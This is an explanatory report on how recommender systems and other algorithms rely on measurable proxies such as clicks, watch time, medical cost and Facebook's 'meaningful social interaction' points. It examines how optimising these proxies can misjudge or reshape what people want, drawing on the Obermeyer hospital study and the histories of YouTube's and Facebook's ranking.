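# Proxies in machine learning and recommender systems: how optimising for what can be measured can change what people want

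## What a proxy is and how a recommender system uses one

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order. The items can be videos, posts, songs, products or other people's accounts. Recommender systems fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, and the rows of suggested products on Amazon. Most use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of what people have done and uses them to predict what they will do next.

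Designers generally want such a system to find things that interest or satisfy the user, but they can't measure interest directly. The system has to work from records of what people did, such as clicking, watching for forty seconds, typing a reply or coming back the next day. Since the early 2000s, critics have worried that online selection gives people the wrong things, narrows what they see and eventually changes what they want. There is good evidence for some of these worries and very little for others. Because they are easy to confuse, this section defines the terms first.

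A *concept* is what a designer cares about but cannot observe directly, such as interest, satisfaction or illness. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the designer uses in its place. *Operationalisation* is the decision to measure a particular concept by a particular proxy. The vocabulary comes from the social sciences, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, urged computer scientists to adopt it (they write "construct" for concept). One of their examples is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. A researcher who uses income as the proxy in effect assumes that status equals income and that income equals recorded income. The first assumption is false for an artist with a fortune and a small income. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up wages over a rolling month, so two monthly pay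 cheques of £1,000 could fall in the same period and be counted as an income of £2,000 a month.

Online platforms make such assumptions all the time, often without writing them down. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of engineers who try to infer attention by predicting click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click.

### A case from medicine: cost in place of illness

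US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick out the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, scores and target of one widely used commercial algorithm, together with the patients' later medical records. Outsiders seldom see this information. The records run from 2013 to 2015, so the results apply to the software as it was then.

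The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but excluding race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital treated that prediction as a risk score, using spending as a proxy for need for care. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically listed for the programme, and for those above the 55th the software prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

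Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 who described themselves as White. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The algorithm's spending forecasts were still about right for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The problem was that the algorithm predicted spending rather than illness. Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that probably include poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices, so even an accurate forecast of spending would understate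 how ill they were.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a corrected list. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each model had to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

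| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts its own target best and the others passably. Predictive accuracy alone could have justified choosing any of the three, but the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with one model as with another. Doctors saw the scores when they decided whom to enrol, but did little to correct for this. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the places at random among patients with similar scores.

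The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the input data or the training procedure. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

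The count of chronic conditions used in the repaired version is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients are less likely to see a doctor when they are ill, the count understates their illness too, and the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

Jacobs and Wallach use the case to explain *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures the intended concept. They say people have to argue for this validity with several kinds of evidence. Medical cost seems a plausible measure of need, and a model can predict it well for new patients, which is the check computer scientists usually run. But it does badly on other checks. Cost depends on access to care as well as health, it varies with race in a direction that need does not, and patients with the same predicted cost differ in health. The same questions apply to clicks,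 which depend on interest but also on an item's position on the screen and how appealing the headline made it sound.

### One item's passage through a recommender

Suppose someone uploads a video about mending a bicycle wheel to a platform that holds billions of items. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by researchers and former industry staff, describes the usual sequence. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough search, called candidate generation, then picks out typically a few hundred items for a particular user, because scoring billions carefully would take far too long. Later steps consider only these candidates, so they cannot recommend the wheel video if the search leaves it out.

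A machine-learning model then evaluates each candidate in more detail. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces the model's task to one question: how did users similar to this one engage with posts similar to this one? *Engagement* here means recorded behaviour towards an item, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, replies, shares and return visits. Two users count as similar mainly because they engaged with the same items.

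A classic way of doing the calculation, which De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) set out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, gives every user and every item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

s(u, i) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

where the p's belong to user u and the q's to item i. With only two numbers, one for "practical" and one for "funny", a user at (0.9, 0.2) and the wheel video at (0.8, 0.1) give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A prank video at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the wheel video is the better match. In a real system nobody writes the labels. The training procedure finds whatever numbers best reproduce past behaviour, and current systems compute the lists with neural networks.

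The model makes a separate prediction for each kind of engagement: the chance that this user will like the video, reply to it, share it, and so on. A formula then combines the predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum includes every action the company has chosen to count. For viewing time, the formula uses a predicted amount instead of a probability. Ordering items by such a score is called *engagement-based ranking*. X published the code of its For You feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), and an unofficial guide to the code on Mintlify gives the same sum. Blocking, muting or reporting an author has a negative weight in that sum, so a post that seems likely to provoke those actions ranks lower.

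In the standard version of this design, the probabilities come from data, but people at the company choose the weights. The following example shows how much influence this gives them over the ranking. The wheel video competes with a post written to start an argument about cycle lanes. A like has weight 1, and only the weight of a reply changes.

| Item | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
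|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel repair | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Cycle-lane quarrel | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.029 |

The repair video ranks first with equal weights, but the quarrel ranks first by a wide margin with the heavier reply weight. The order flips at a reply weight of 1.5, where 0.010 + 0.001w = 0.004 + 0.005w. The user's tastes, the two items and the model's predictions are the same throughout. Facebook's 2018 weights are the best-known real example of such a choice. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, platforms revise their weights frequently, so any published set shows only the weights in use at one time.

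Before the feed appears, a last step rearranges the top items, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen. Then the user responds or scrolls past, and the platform logs what happened. Those logs become training data for the next version of the model.

The log is incomplete, partly because the system chooses which items to show. It has no response to items the user never saw, so a missing response to the wheel video may mean that the user wasn't interested or never had the chance to watch it. De Pasquale and colleagues call this problem exposure bias. The recorded responses reflect placement as well as interest, because people look more at items at the top. Engineers can correct for placement, but the correction is also an estimate.

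### Why companies settle for engagement

Engagement is a proxy for the user's interest and also for things the company wants for itself. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people spend more time in front of advertisements, and it can use data on their activity to target the advertisements better. A platform that sells subscriptions needs people to keep paying. Both therefore care about *retention*, which companies track by counting how many people open the service each day or month. So the company ranks items by predicted clicks and likes, hoping that these lead to actual engagement, that engagement brings people back, and that returning users bring in revenue. Engagement and retention also reflect the user's interest, because people presumably engage with and return to what interests them. Any one of these assumptions can be false even when the others are true.

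Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that revenue and retention are of little use as direct goals for an algorithm that has to pick one post for one user now, because nobody can trace next year's subscription back to that post. A click arrives within seconds, belongs to a known item and costs the company almost nothing to collect. The volume of such data is also enormous. Narayanan estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, and skips half the videos, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Questionnaires cover only a small fraction of users and of the times items are shown. Platforms train models to predict the missing answers, but *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to one company, its predictions typically had a correlation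 of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers.

The company's schedule has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguish four levels at which a company pursues a metric. The top level is company-wide goals such as daily users and revenue. Below that, teams have goals over six to twelve months, which they check against a group of users who did not receive the new features. Decisions to launch a feature rest on tests of one or two weeks, which cannot detect a benefit or harm that takes a year to appear. The bottom level is the ranking formula, which must score each item immediately.

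Engagement is a fairly good proxy for retention. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms kept some users on a *chronological feed* (posts from followed accounts, newest first) for months or years, and that those users spent less time on the service and returned less often. The comparison somewhat overstates how well engagement works, since the normal feeds in these experiments also used other signals, such as measures of quality.

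Short-run results can also be the opposite of long-run results. Facebook once gave a random group of users a formula with fewer of the terms that push down clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, this group was more active than other users and viewed about 0.4% more items, but after two years it was less active. A team that stopped the experiment after a month would have been wrong even about what was good for the company.

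None of this establishes that users get what is good for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) studies the gap between engagement and benefit in a mathematical model where most users prefer popular items, a minority prefer niche ones, and everyone can always turn down everything on offer. In this model, a system that maximises engagement can lose much of the benefit users might have had. A system that mixes popular and niche items early on, and learns from users' choices, comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and benefit. The users are invented, but the result does show that high engagement and high benefit can coexist, and that high engagement does not guarantee high benefit.

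### Preferences and changes in preference

In economics, a *revealed preference* is one inferred from what a person does, an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. A *stated preference* is one that a person reports when asked. Revealed preferences can mislead because people act on impulse, and stated preferences can mislead because people shade their answers or respond to the wording of the question. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that nobody can work out from behaviour both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it without adding assumptions about what is good for people. For example, a man who watches videos until three in the morning may love them, or he may want to sleep and lack the will to stop, and the log of his viewing would be the same in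 both cases.

Revealed and stated preferences do differ in practice. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Moehring and colleagues do not dispute this pattern, but they dispute his view that it is natural, since ranking encourages creators to make such posts. They also warn against treating all behaviour alike, because a long comment or a bookmark takes some thought, while a like may take none.

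An *inferred preference* is the system's estimate of what a person wants, computed from past behaviour, and it can be wrong. A *preference shift* is a change in what the person wants. Suppose a system shows a woman a chess video for the first time, records that she watched it to the end, and raises its estimate of her interest. She may have liked chess for years, in which case only the estimate changed. Or the video may have given her a new taste; Franklin and colleagues review evidence that behaviour can come before a preference and produce it. A log of her watching more and more chess videos would be consistent with both explanations, which makes them hard to tell apart.

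A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which recommendations shape people's behaviour and the recommender learns from that behaviour to make its next recommendations. Every recommender that learns from its own logs has such a loop. Researchers have to measure whether it narrows, widens or barely changes what people see.

*Filter bubble* and *echo chamber* are popular terms for two ways in which the range of content people see might narrow. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content produced by personalised selection. The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term with his 2011 book of that name. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own and those views are reinforced, whoever selects the content. The term owes much of its political use to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who could choose their own news would mostly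 hear their own views. Someone who follows only political allies on a chronological feed may be in an echo chamber without any personalised ranking. A recommender system could also create a filter bubble that contains no opinions, for example by filling a feed with nothing but bicycle repair. A narrow feed does not necessarily change anyone's mind.

### Goodhart's law and the questions to ask

The general worry about proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo record in *Goodhart's Law*.

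Goodhart's law is too strong as a universal rule, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) helps to show when it applies. The simplest case in the paper is noise. Suppose a proxy equals the goal plus a random error, and the goal and error both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. An item with a proxy value of 4 then has an expected goal value of only 2, because on average half of its score is error. A recommender runs into this shortfall constantly because it shows only the few highest scorers out of hundreds. The chosen items are still better on average than items picked at random, so noise alone makes a proxy less useful than it appears but not harmful.

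In more serious cases, the proxy stops matching what it is meant to measure. Longer viewing may indicate more interest within the usual range, but very long viewing may indicate something closer to compulsion. When a system puts an item at the top, the item gets more clicks without being any more interesting. Creators who learn that the system counts likes will beg for them, which makes a like weaker evidence of what the viewer wants.

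Using a proxy can go wrong in three ways, and a single case may involve some of them but not others. First, the proxy may not match the concept it stands for. This happened in the hospital study, where better forecasts of spending would not have helped. Second, the system may infer a person's preferences incorrectly, even from a well-chosen proxy. This could happen if the wheel video was never shown to people who would have enjoyed it and the model treated their lack of response as a lack of interest. Third, the person's preferences may change. Click records alone cannot show whether this has happened. A researcher needs a separate measure of what the person wants before and after seeing the recommendations, and preferably a comparable group of people who saw something else.

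## YouTube's change of target from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube has changed its recommender's target several times since 2011 and has explained the changes in blog posts and engineering papers. The posts are the company's own account and mostly lack data, but they give outsiders a rare description of what engineers found wrong with each proxy after a ranking system had started to optimise it.

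When YouTube began building recommendations in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity, so someone who mostly watched cooking videos would be offered the latest sport and music. By 2011 the engineers were using machine learning, with clicks as the target. Views rose sharply, but people often moved from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* tells the story through Cristos Goodrow, who took over search and recommendations in early 2012.

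In a 2021 YouTube post, Goodrow gave the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail seem to promise them, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next two videos also show fans talking. Each wrong video adds a click, so a long, annoying search scores higher on clicks than one that succeeds straight away.

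### The move to watch time

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. From the following week, time watched would be the main signal for choosing these videos, though clicks would still count. YouTube extended the change to its search results that October.

According to a YouTube post from August 2012, the system was now to suggest videos that increased the time a viewer would spend on YouTube, including time spent on videos after the next one. The post also gives commercial reasons for seeking more viewing. Viewers were watching over 4 billion hours a month, but the average household still spent several hours a day watching television, and more viewing meant more revenue for YouTube's partners. From the beginning, watch time was a proxy for both viewers' interest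 and the company's growth.

According to Goodrow's 2021 post, views fell by 20% immediately. The effect on total viewing time is less clear. YouTube said in August 2012 that it had risen at once and kept rising. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, a trade report from the same year, says that total time on the site fell, although average viewing time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If views fall by 20%, viewing time per video has to rise by 25% to keep the total level, and Softpedia's figures show a rise of about 17%. But the 20% and the 17% may cover different periods, so this comparison doesn't settle whether total viewing time rose or fell.

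Creators adapted quickly. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others lengthened theirs to accumulate more watch time. YouTube told both groups that they had misread the target, which was a video's contribution to the whole viewing session.

### How the 2016 model estimated watch time

To rank videos by watch time, the system must estimate the expected watch time from showing one thumbnail to one person. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube made this estimate at the time.

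Each showing of a video's thumbnail is an *impression*. Most impressions don't lead to a click, so they result in no viewing. The engineers started from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If people click on 5 impressions out of 100, the odds of a click are 5/95.

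The 2016 model changes how much each impression counts in training. An unclicked impression counts as one. A clicked impression counts as the length of time the person went on to watch, so a click followed by ten minutes of viewing has the weight of ten ordinary clicks. For N impressions and k clicks, with Tᵢ minutes watched after click i, the model learns these odds:

odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by N gives

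odds = (ΣTᵢ / N) / (1 − k/N) = (average watch time per impression) / (1 − click rate)

When the click rate is small, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, and the odds are close to the average watch time per impression. If 100 impressions lead to 5 clicks and 50 minutes of viewing, the odds are 50/95, or about 0.53, which is about 5% above the true average of 0.50 minutes per impression. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), which restates the derivation, puts YouTube's click rate at around 1%, where the error would also be about 1%. A neural network makes the estimate separately for each combination of user and video. Since logistic regression produces the logarithm of the odds, YouTube took the exponential of the output and ranked videos by the result.

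The following table applies the method to three imaginary videos, including the wheel-repair video from the previous section.

| Video | Clicks per 100 impressions | Minutes watched per click | True minutes per impression | Weighted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk disguised as match footage | 12 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Wheel repair | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Drawn-out mystery | 4 | 30 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

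The disguised talk ranks first when the system uses clicks and last, by a wide margin, when it uses watch time, which is the correction YouTube wanted. But ranking by watch time also puts the mystery first, whether its viewers were enthralled or spent half an hour waiting for an answer that never came.

The approximation fails when clicks are common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* simulates a case in which people click on half of all impressions, and the model estimates an average watch time of 12.6 when the true average is 6.3. *CREAD* (2024) points out a more basic problem with short-video feeds, where videos play automatically, so no click separates watched impressions from unwatched ones.

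### What watch time left out

Watch time depends on how long a video is as well as on how much people like it. Someone who gives up on a lecture after ten minutes adds more watch time than someone who loves a three-minute song and plays it once. Engineers call this duration bias. *CREAD* describes a correction that groups videos of similar length before predicting how long people will watch them.

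Fortune (2019) reported that people inside and outside YouTube thought the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and that the company was working on a measure called "quality watch time". Goodrow disputed part of this in a 2021 post, writing that YouTube had seen no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average than others. Goodrow also wrote that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

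If that figure is right, the ranking had been promoting videos that reduced the total time people spent watching YouTube. This could happen if people watched the videos a lot when they were shown, but the videos put them off watching other things later. An estimate for a single impression would miss that later effect. YouTube hasn't published the method behind the figure. A later section covers experiments testing whether YouTube's recommendations lead people towards extreme material.

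Goodrow also admits that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. He regretted those hours, but they all count as watch time.

### Asking viewers

By January 2019 YouTube said it had moved its focus from views to satisfaction, which it measured with likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent". According to the 2021 post, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, then asks why if the rating is low or high. Only videos that get four or five stars count towards what YouTube calls "valued watchtime".

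This can reverse the order of the last two videos in the table. Suppose 90% of the people who watched the wheel repair would give it at least four stars, compared with 30% for the mystery, and that satisfied viewers watched for as long as everyone else. The wheel repair then averages 0.45 valued minutes per impression and the mystery 0.36.

Survey ratings are hard to collect. vidIQ's *YouTube Algorithm Guide*, from a company that sells tools to creators, quotes a YouTube employee who says that a viewer may get one or two surveys a month. A regular viewer might watch hundreds of videos in that time. YouTube therefore trained a model on the answers it receives to predict how everyone else would have answered. It checks the predictions against some answers kept out of the training data.

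The check is sensible, but it uses only answers from people who chose to reply. If delighted and furious viewers reply more often than mildly bored ones, both the training data and the held-back answers will come mostly from the first two groups, and the predictions can look accurate while being wrong about bored viewers. YouTube has not published the response rate or the accuracy of the predictions. Cunningham and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.2 for one unnamed company, which is not encouraging.

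Predicted ratings are also somewhat circular. Surveys are meant to reveal what behaviour doesn't, but for a viewer who never answered one, the prediction has to come largely from behaviour. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) makes this criticism of research in the field generally, noting that satisfaction answers are extremely sparse and that most methods for stretching them still rely on behavioural proxies. Surveys still help, because the model learns from them which kinds of behaviour tend to go with high ratings, but for most viewers and most videos the system is still using an inferred preference.

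Viewer satisfaction, even if measured perfectly, is not YouTube's only aim. Goodrow's post gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube does not want to recommend these, so it has human evaluators rate videos and channels for accuracy and potential harm, trains a model on their ratings and demotes whatever the model classifies as borderline. The company reports that after it started doing this in 2019, US watch time from recommendations of borderline videos on channels viewers didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

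### The 2019 ranker and the correction for position

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, described a later version of the ranking stage, which chose the videos suggested alongside the one a person was watching. Its starting point is that no single behaviour reliably reflects how useful a video was, since people can click on a video and end up disliking it. So the model makes several predictions for each candidate. Some concern engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching. Others concern what the paper calls satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. (Likes are engagement in the sense this report uses, so the paper's two categories don't line up exactly with behaviour and stated preference.)

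A formula multiplies the predictions together, with weights that engineers set by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction.

Training one network to make all these predictions can make some of them less accurate when the behaviours have little to do with each other. Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the shared network with several smaller ones, called experts, and let each prediction draw on its own mixture of them. In a test on live YouTube traffic, they compared two larger networks with a small conventional one. The larger conventional network raised the time people spent watching recommended videos by 0.10% and survey satisfaction by 1.89%. A network of the same larger size with eight experts raised them by 0.45% and 3.07%. Both measures improved, so the test doesn't show whether YouTube would accept less viewing time in return for higher satisfaction.

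The paper also deals with *position bias*, the effect of placement on clicks mentioned in the previous section. A model trained on those clicks learns to favour whatever the previous model placed at the top. This feedback loop can occur even if nobody's tastes change.

Suppose that moving a video from ninth place to first doubles the odds of a click. Video A was shown first and got clicks on 10% of impressions, which is odds of 0.111. Video B was shown ninth and got clicks on 8%. In ninth place, A's odds would halve to 0.056, a click rate of about 5.3%. B is therefore the more attractive video, even though A has the higher click rate in the raw log.

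To make this kind of correction, YouTube added a small side network that takes only inputs such as a video's position and the type of device. During training, the system adds the side network's output to the main network's estimate, so the side network can account for clicks due to placement while the main network learns how well the video suits the viewer. The engineers hid the position in 10% of cases to keep the model from relying on it too heavily. When the system ranks new candidates, which have no position yet, it treats the position as missing.

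In a live test, this raised engagement by 0.24%. Giving the position to the main network as another input lowered engagement by 0.07%, and a third method raised it by 0.01%. Placement and quality are hard to separate without shuffling the list at random, because the previous ranker tended to put good videos at the top. Zhao and colleagues chose their method partly to avoid the drawbacks of shuffling. They report the effect on engagement but not on survey satisfaction, and they acknowledge that the training data contain other biases, some unknown.

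### What YouTube says it optimises now

The 2016 and 2019 papers describe earlier systems, and YouTube has not published its current ranking formula. According to YouTube's help page, the algorithm aims to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Todd Beaupré, the senior director responsible for growth and discovery, has made a similar case in interviews. Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* reports his view that satisfaction and feedback matter as well as watch time.

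In an interview that YouTube released on 1 September 2026, Beaupré said that YouTube aims for long-term value to the user, which it judges by whether people come back and feel that the platform delivered, PPC Land reports. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," he said. The weight of each signal varies between people, and from moment to moment for the same person. For instance, time spent may matter more on a television, and a like or dislike may matter more on a phone, where the button is easier to press.

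YouTube can't measure long-term satisfaction directly, so it still needs proxies, and the old ones remain in use. It lists satisfaction surveys among its signals, alongside viewing behaviour. In December 2025 it introduced a feature that lets creators test several titles for a video, and it picks the winner by watch time per impression, the quantity that the 2016 model estimated. YouTube also gave up some evidence of dissatisfaction in June 2026, when it replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its feed of short videos, with a heart.

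Some creators believe that YouTube is pushing longer videos, but Beaupré denies that the system creates the demand it measures. He says people now watch on televisions, want longer videos there, and get them recommended for that reason. PPC Land objects that YouTube also redesigns the screens on which people choose, and that nobody outside the company can separate the effect of demand from the effect of the layout. They would be hard to separate with YouTube's own measures too, because a taste for long videos that YouTube had created would also produce long viewing, five-star ratings and return visits.

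## Facebook's 2018 points system for likes, comments and shares

While YouTube was adding surveys to watch time, Facebook was moving away from time as its proxy. In January 2018 it announced that its News Feed, the ranked list of posts people see when they open the site, would favour "meaningful social interactions", which staff shortened to MSI. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote that the system would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a widely discussed news article.

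Facebook's points system was meant to measure contact between people that is good for them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively consuming media was worse for well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

Facebook also had a commercial reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reconstructed the decision in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. MSI therefore had to serve as a proxy for both users' well-being and a revival of activity, although a rising number of comments is much better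 evidence of activity than of well-being.

### How Facebook set the points

In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes an internal note from December 2017 on the origin of the points. Facebook built the first version in just over a month. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

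Staff also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual to estimate how many more posts people would write as a result. The points therefore partly reflected how much each kind of feedback led people to post again. This was useful to Facebook because activity was falling, but people may post again because somebody insulted them as well as because friends were kind about a new baby.

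For the first half of 2018, the note gives these values:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad, angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly words), so "You are an absolute disgrace" would qualify but "So happy for you" would not. Facebook could then adjust the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

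The closeness multiplier follows from the survey, but the rest of the points system is far from what people mean by a meaningful interaction. For *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or tangible impact. A word count can't detect such an impact or show whether it was welcome.

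Facebook also used MSI at several of the levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish, as a goal for the News Feed team, a condition for launching new features and a guide to the ranking weights. This made mistakes in the points harder to notice, because a change that produced more hostile comments would also look like progress towards the team's goal.

### A family photograph against a quarrel

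Suppose a photograph of a family wedding and the quarrel about cycle lanes from earlier in this report compete for the same place in a feed. The table shows what each post might receive from 1,000 viewers. Short comments count for 15 points because, according to Merrill and Oremus's Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021), a comment consisting only of "yes" had that value until 2020.

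| Action | Points each | Photograph: actions | Photograph: points | Quarrel: actions | Quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 20 | 100 | 30 | 150 |
| Plain reshare | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Short comment | 15 | 12 | 180 | 10 | 150 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 30 | 900 |
| Total | | 234 | 540 | 100 | 1,270 |

The photograph gets less than half as many points as the quarrel, despite getting more than twice as many responses. Comments of five words or more supply 900 of the quarrel's 1,270 points, and the formula counts them regardless of their content.

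The closeness multiplier can change which post scores higher. If the people quarrelling are strangers, the quarrel's total falls to 381, which is lower than the photograph's. It falls only to 635 if they belong to the same group, so the quarrel still scores higher.

Facebook was also more likely to show someone a post if its system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. Staff called this "downstream MSI". Facebook has not published how many points it added. If each of the quarrel's ten reshares is expected to bring 20 more points, the quarrel between strangers scores 581 and again overtakes the photograph, which nobody reshares. Long chains mostly carry a post to people who don't know its author, so downstream MSI worked against the closeness multiplier, which favoured friends and family.

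### Which content gained

The change did some of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. One internal memo reported that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances.

The evidence on time spent is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz describes a November 2019 note that lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose. Both could be right, since the measures are different. According to the same note, MSI reduced daily use among Android owners in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team no longer thought it was an effective way to increase visits.

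Users were less pleased than their activity suggested. When data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Researchers also found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new formula favoured.

A memo from November 2018 reported that posts linking to articles on BuzzFeed, an online publisher known for quizzes and lists, got more clicks on the link when they had more negative comments. A check of 13 other popular publishers and sites found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is only a correlation. An alarming story could attract both clicks and angry comments without either causing the other. But a system that counts both will favour the story whether or not one causes the other.

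### Publishers and parties change what they make

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that autumn. A BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

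Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm, according to an internal report from April 2019. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

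These are the producers' own accounts, and producers had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and parties that run nasty campaigns would rather blame an algorithm than themselves. Outside measurements are suggestive but can't isolate the cause either. About fourteen months after the change, an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip, reported by Nieman Lab, found that divisive topics had risen and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab also noted that such content might have risen regardless of the algorithm. Still, parties in several countries described the same incentive, which is the one the points system would create.

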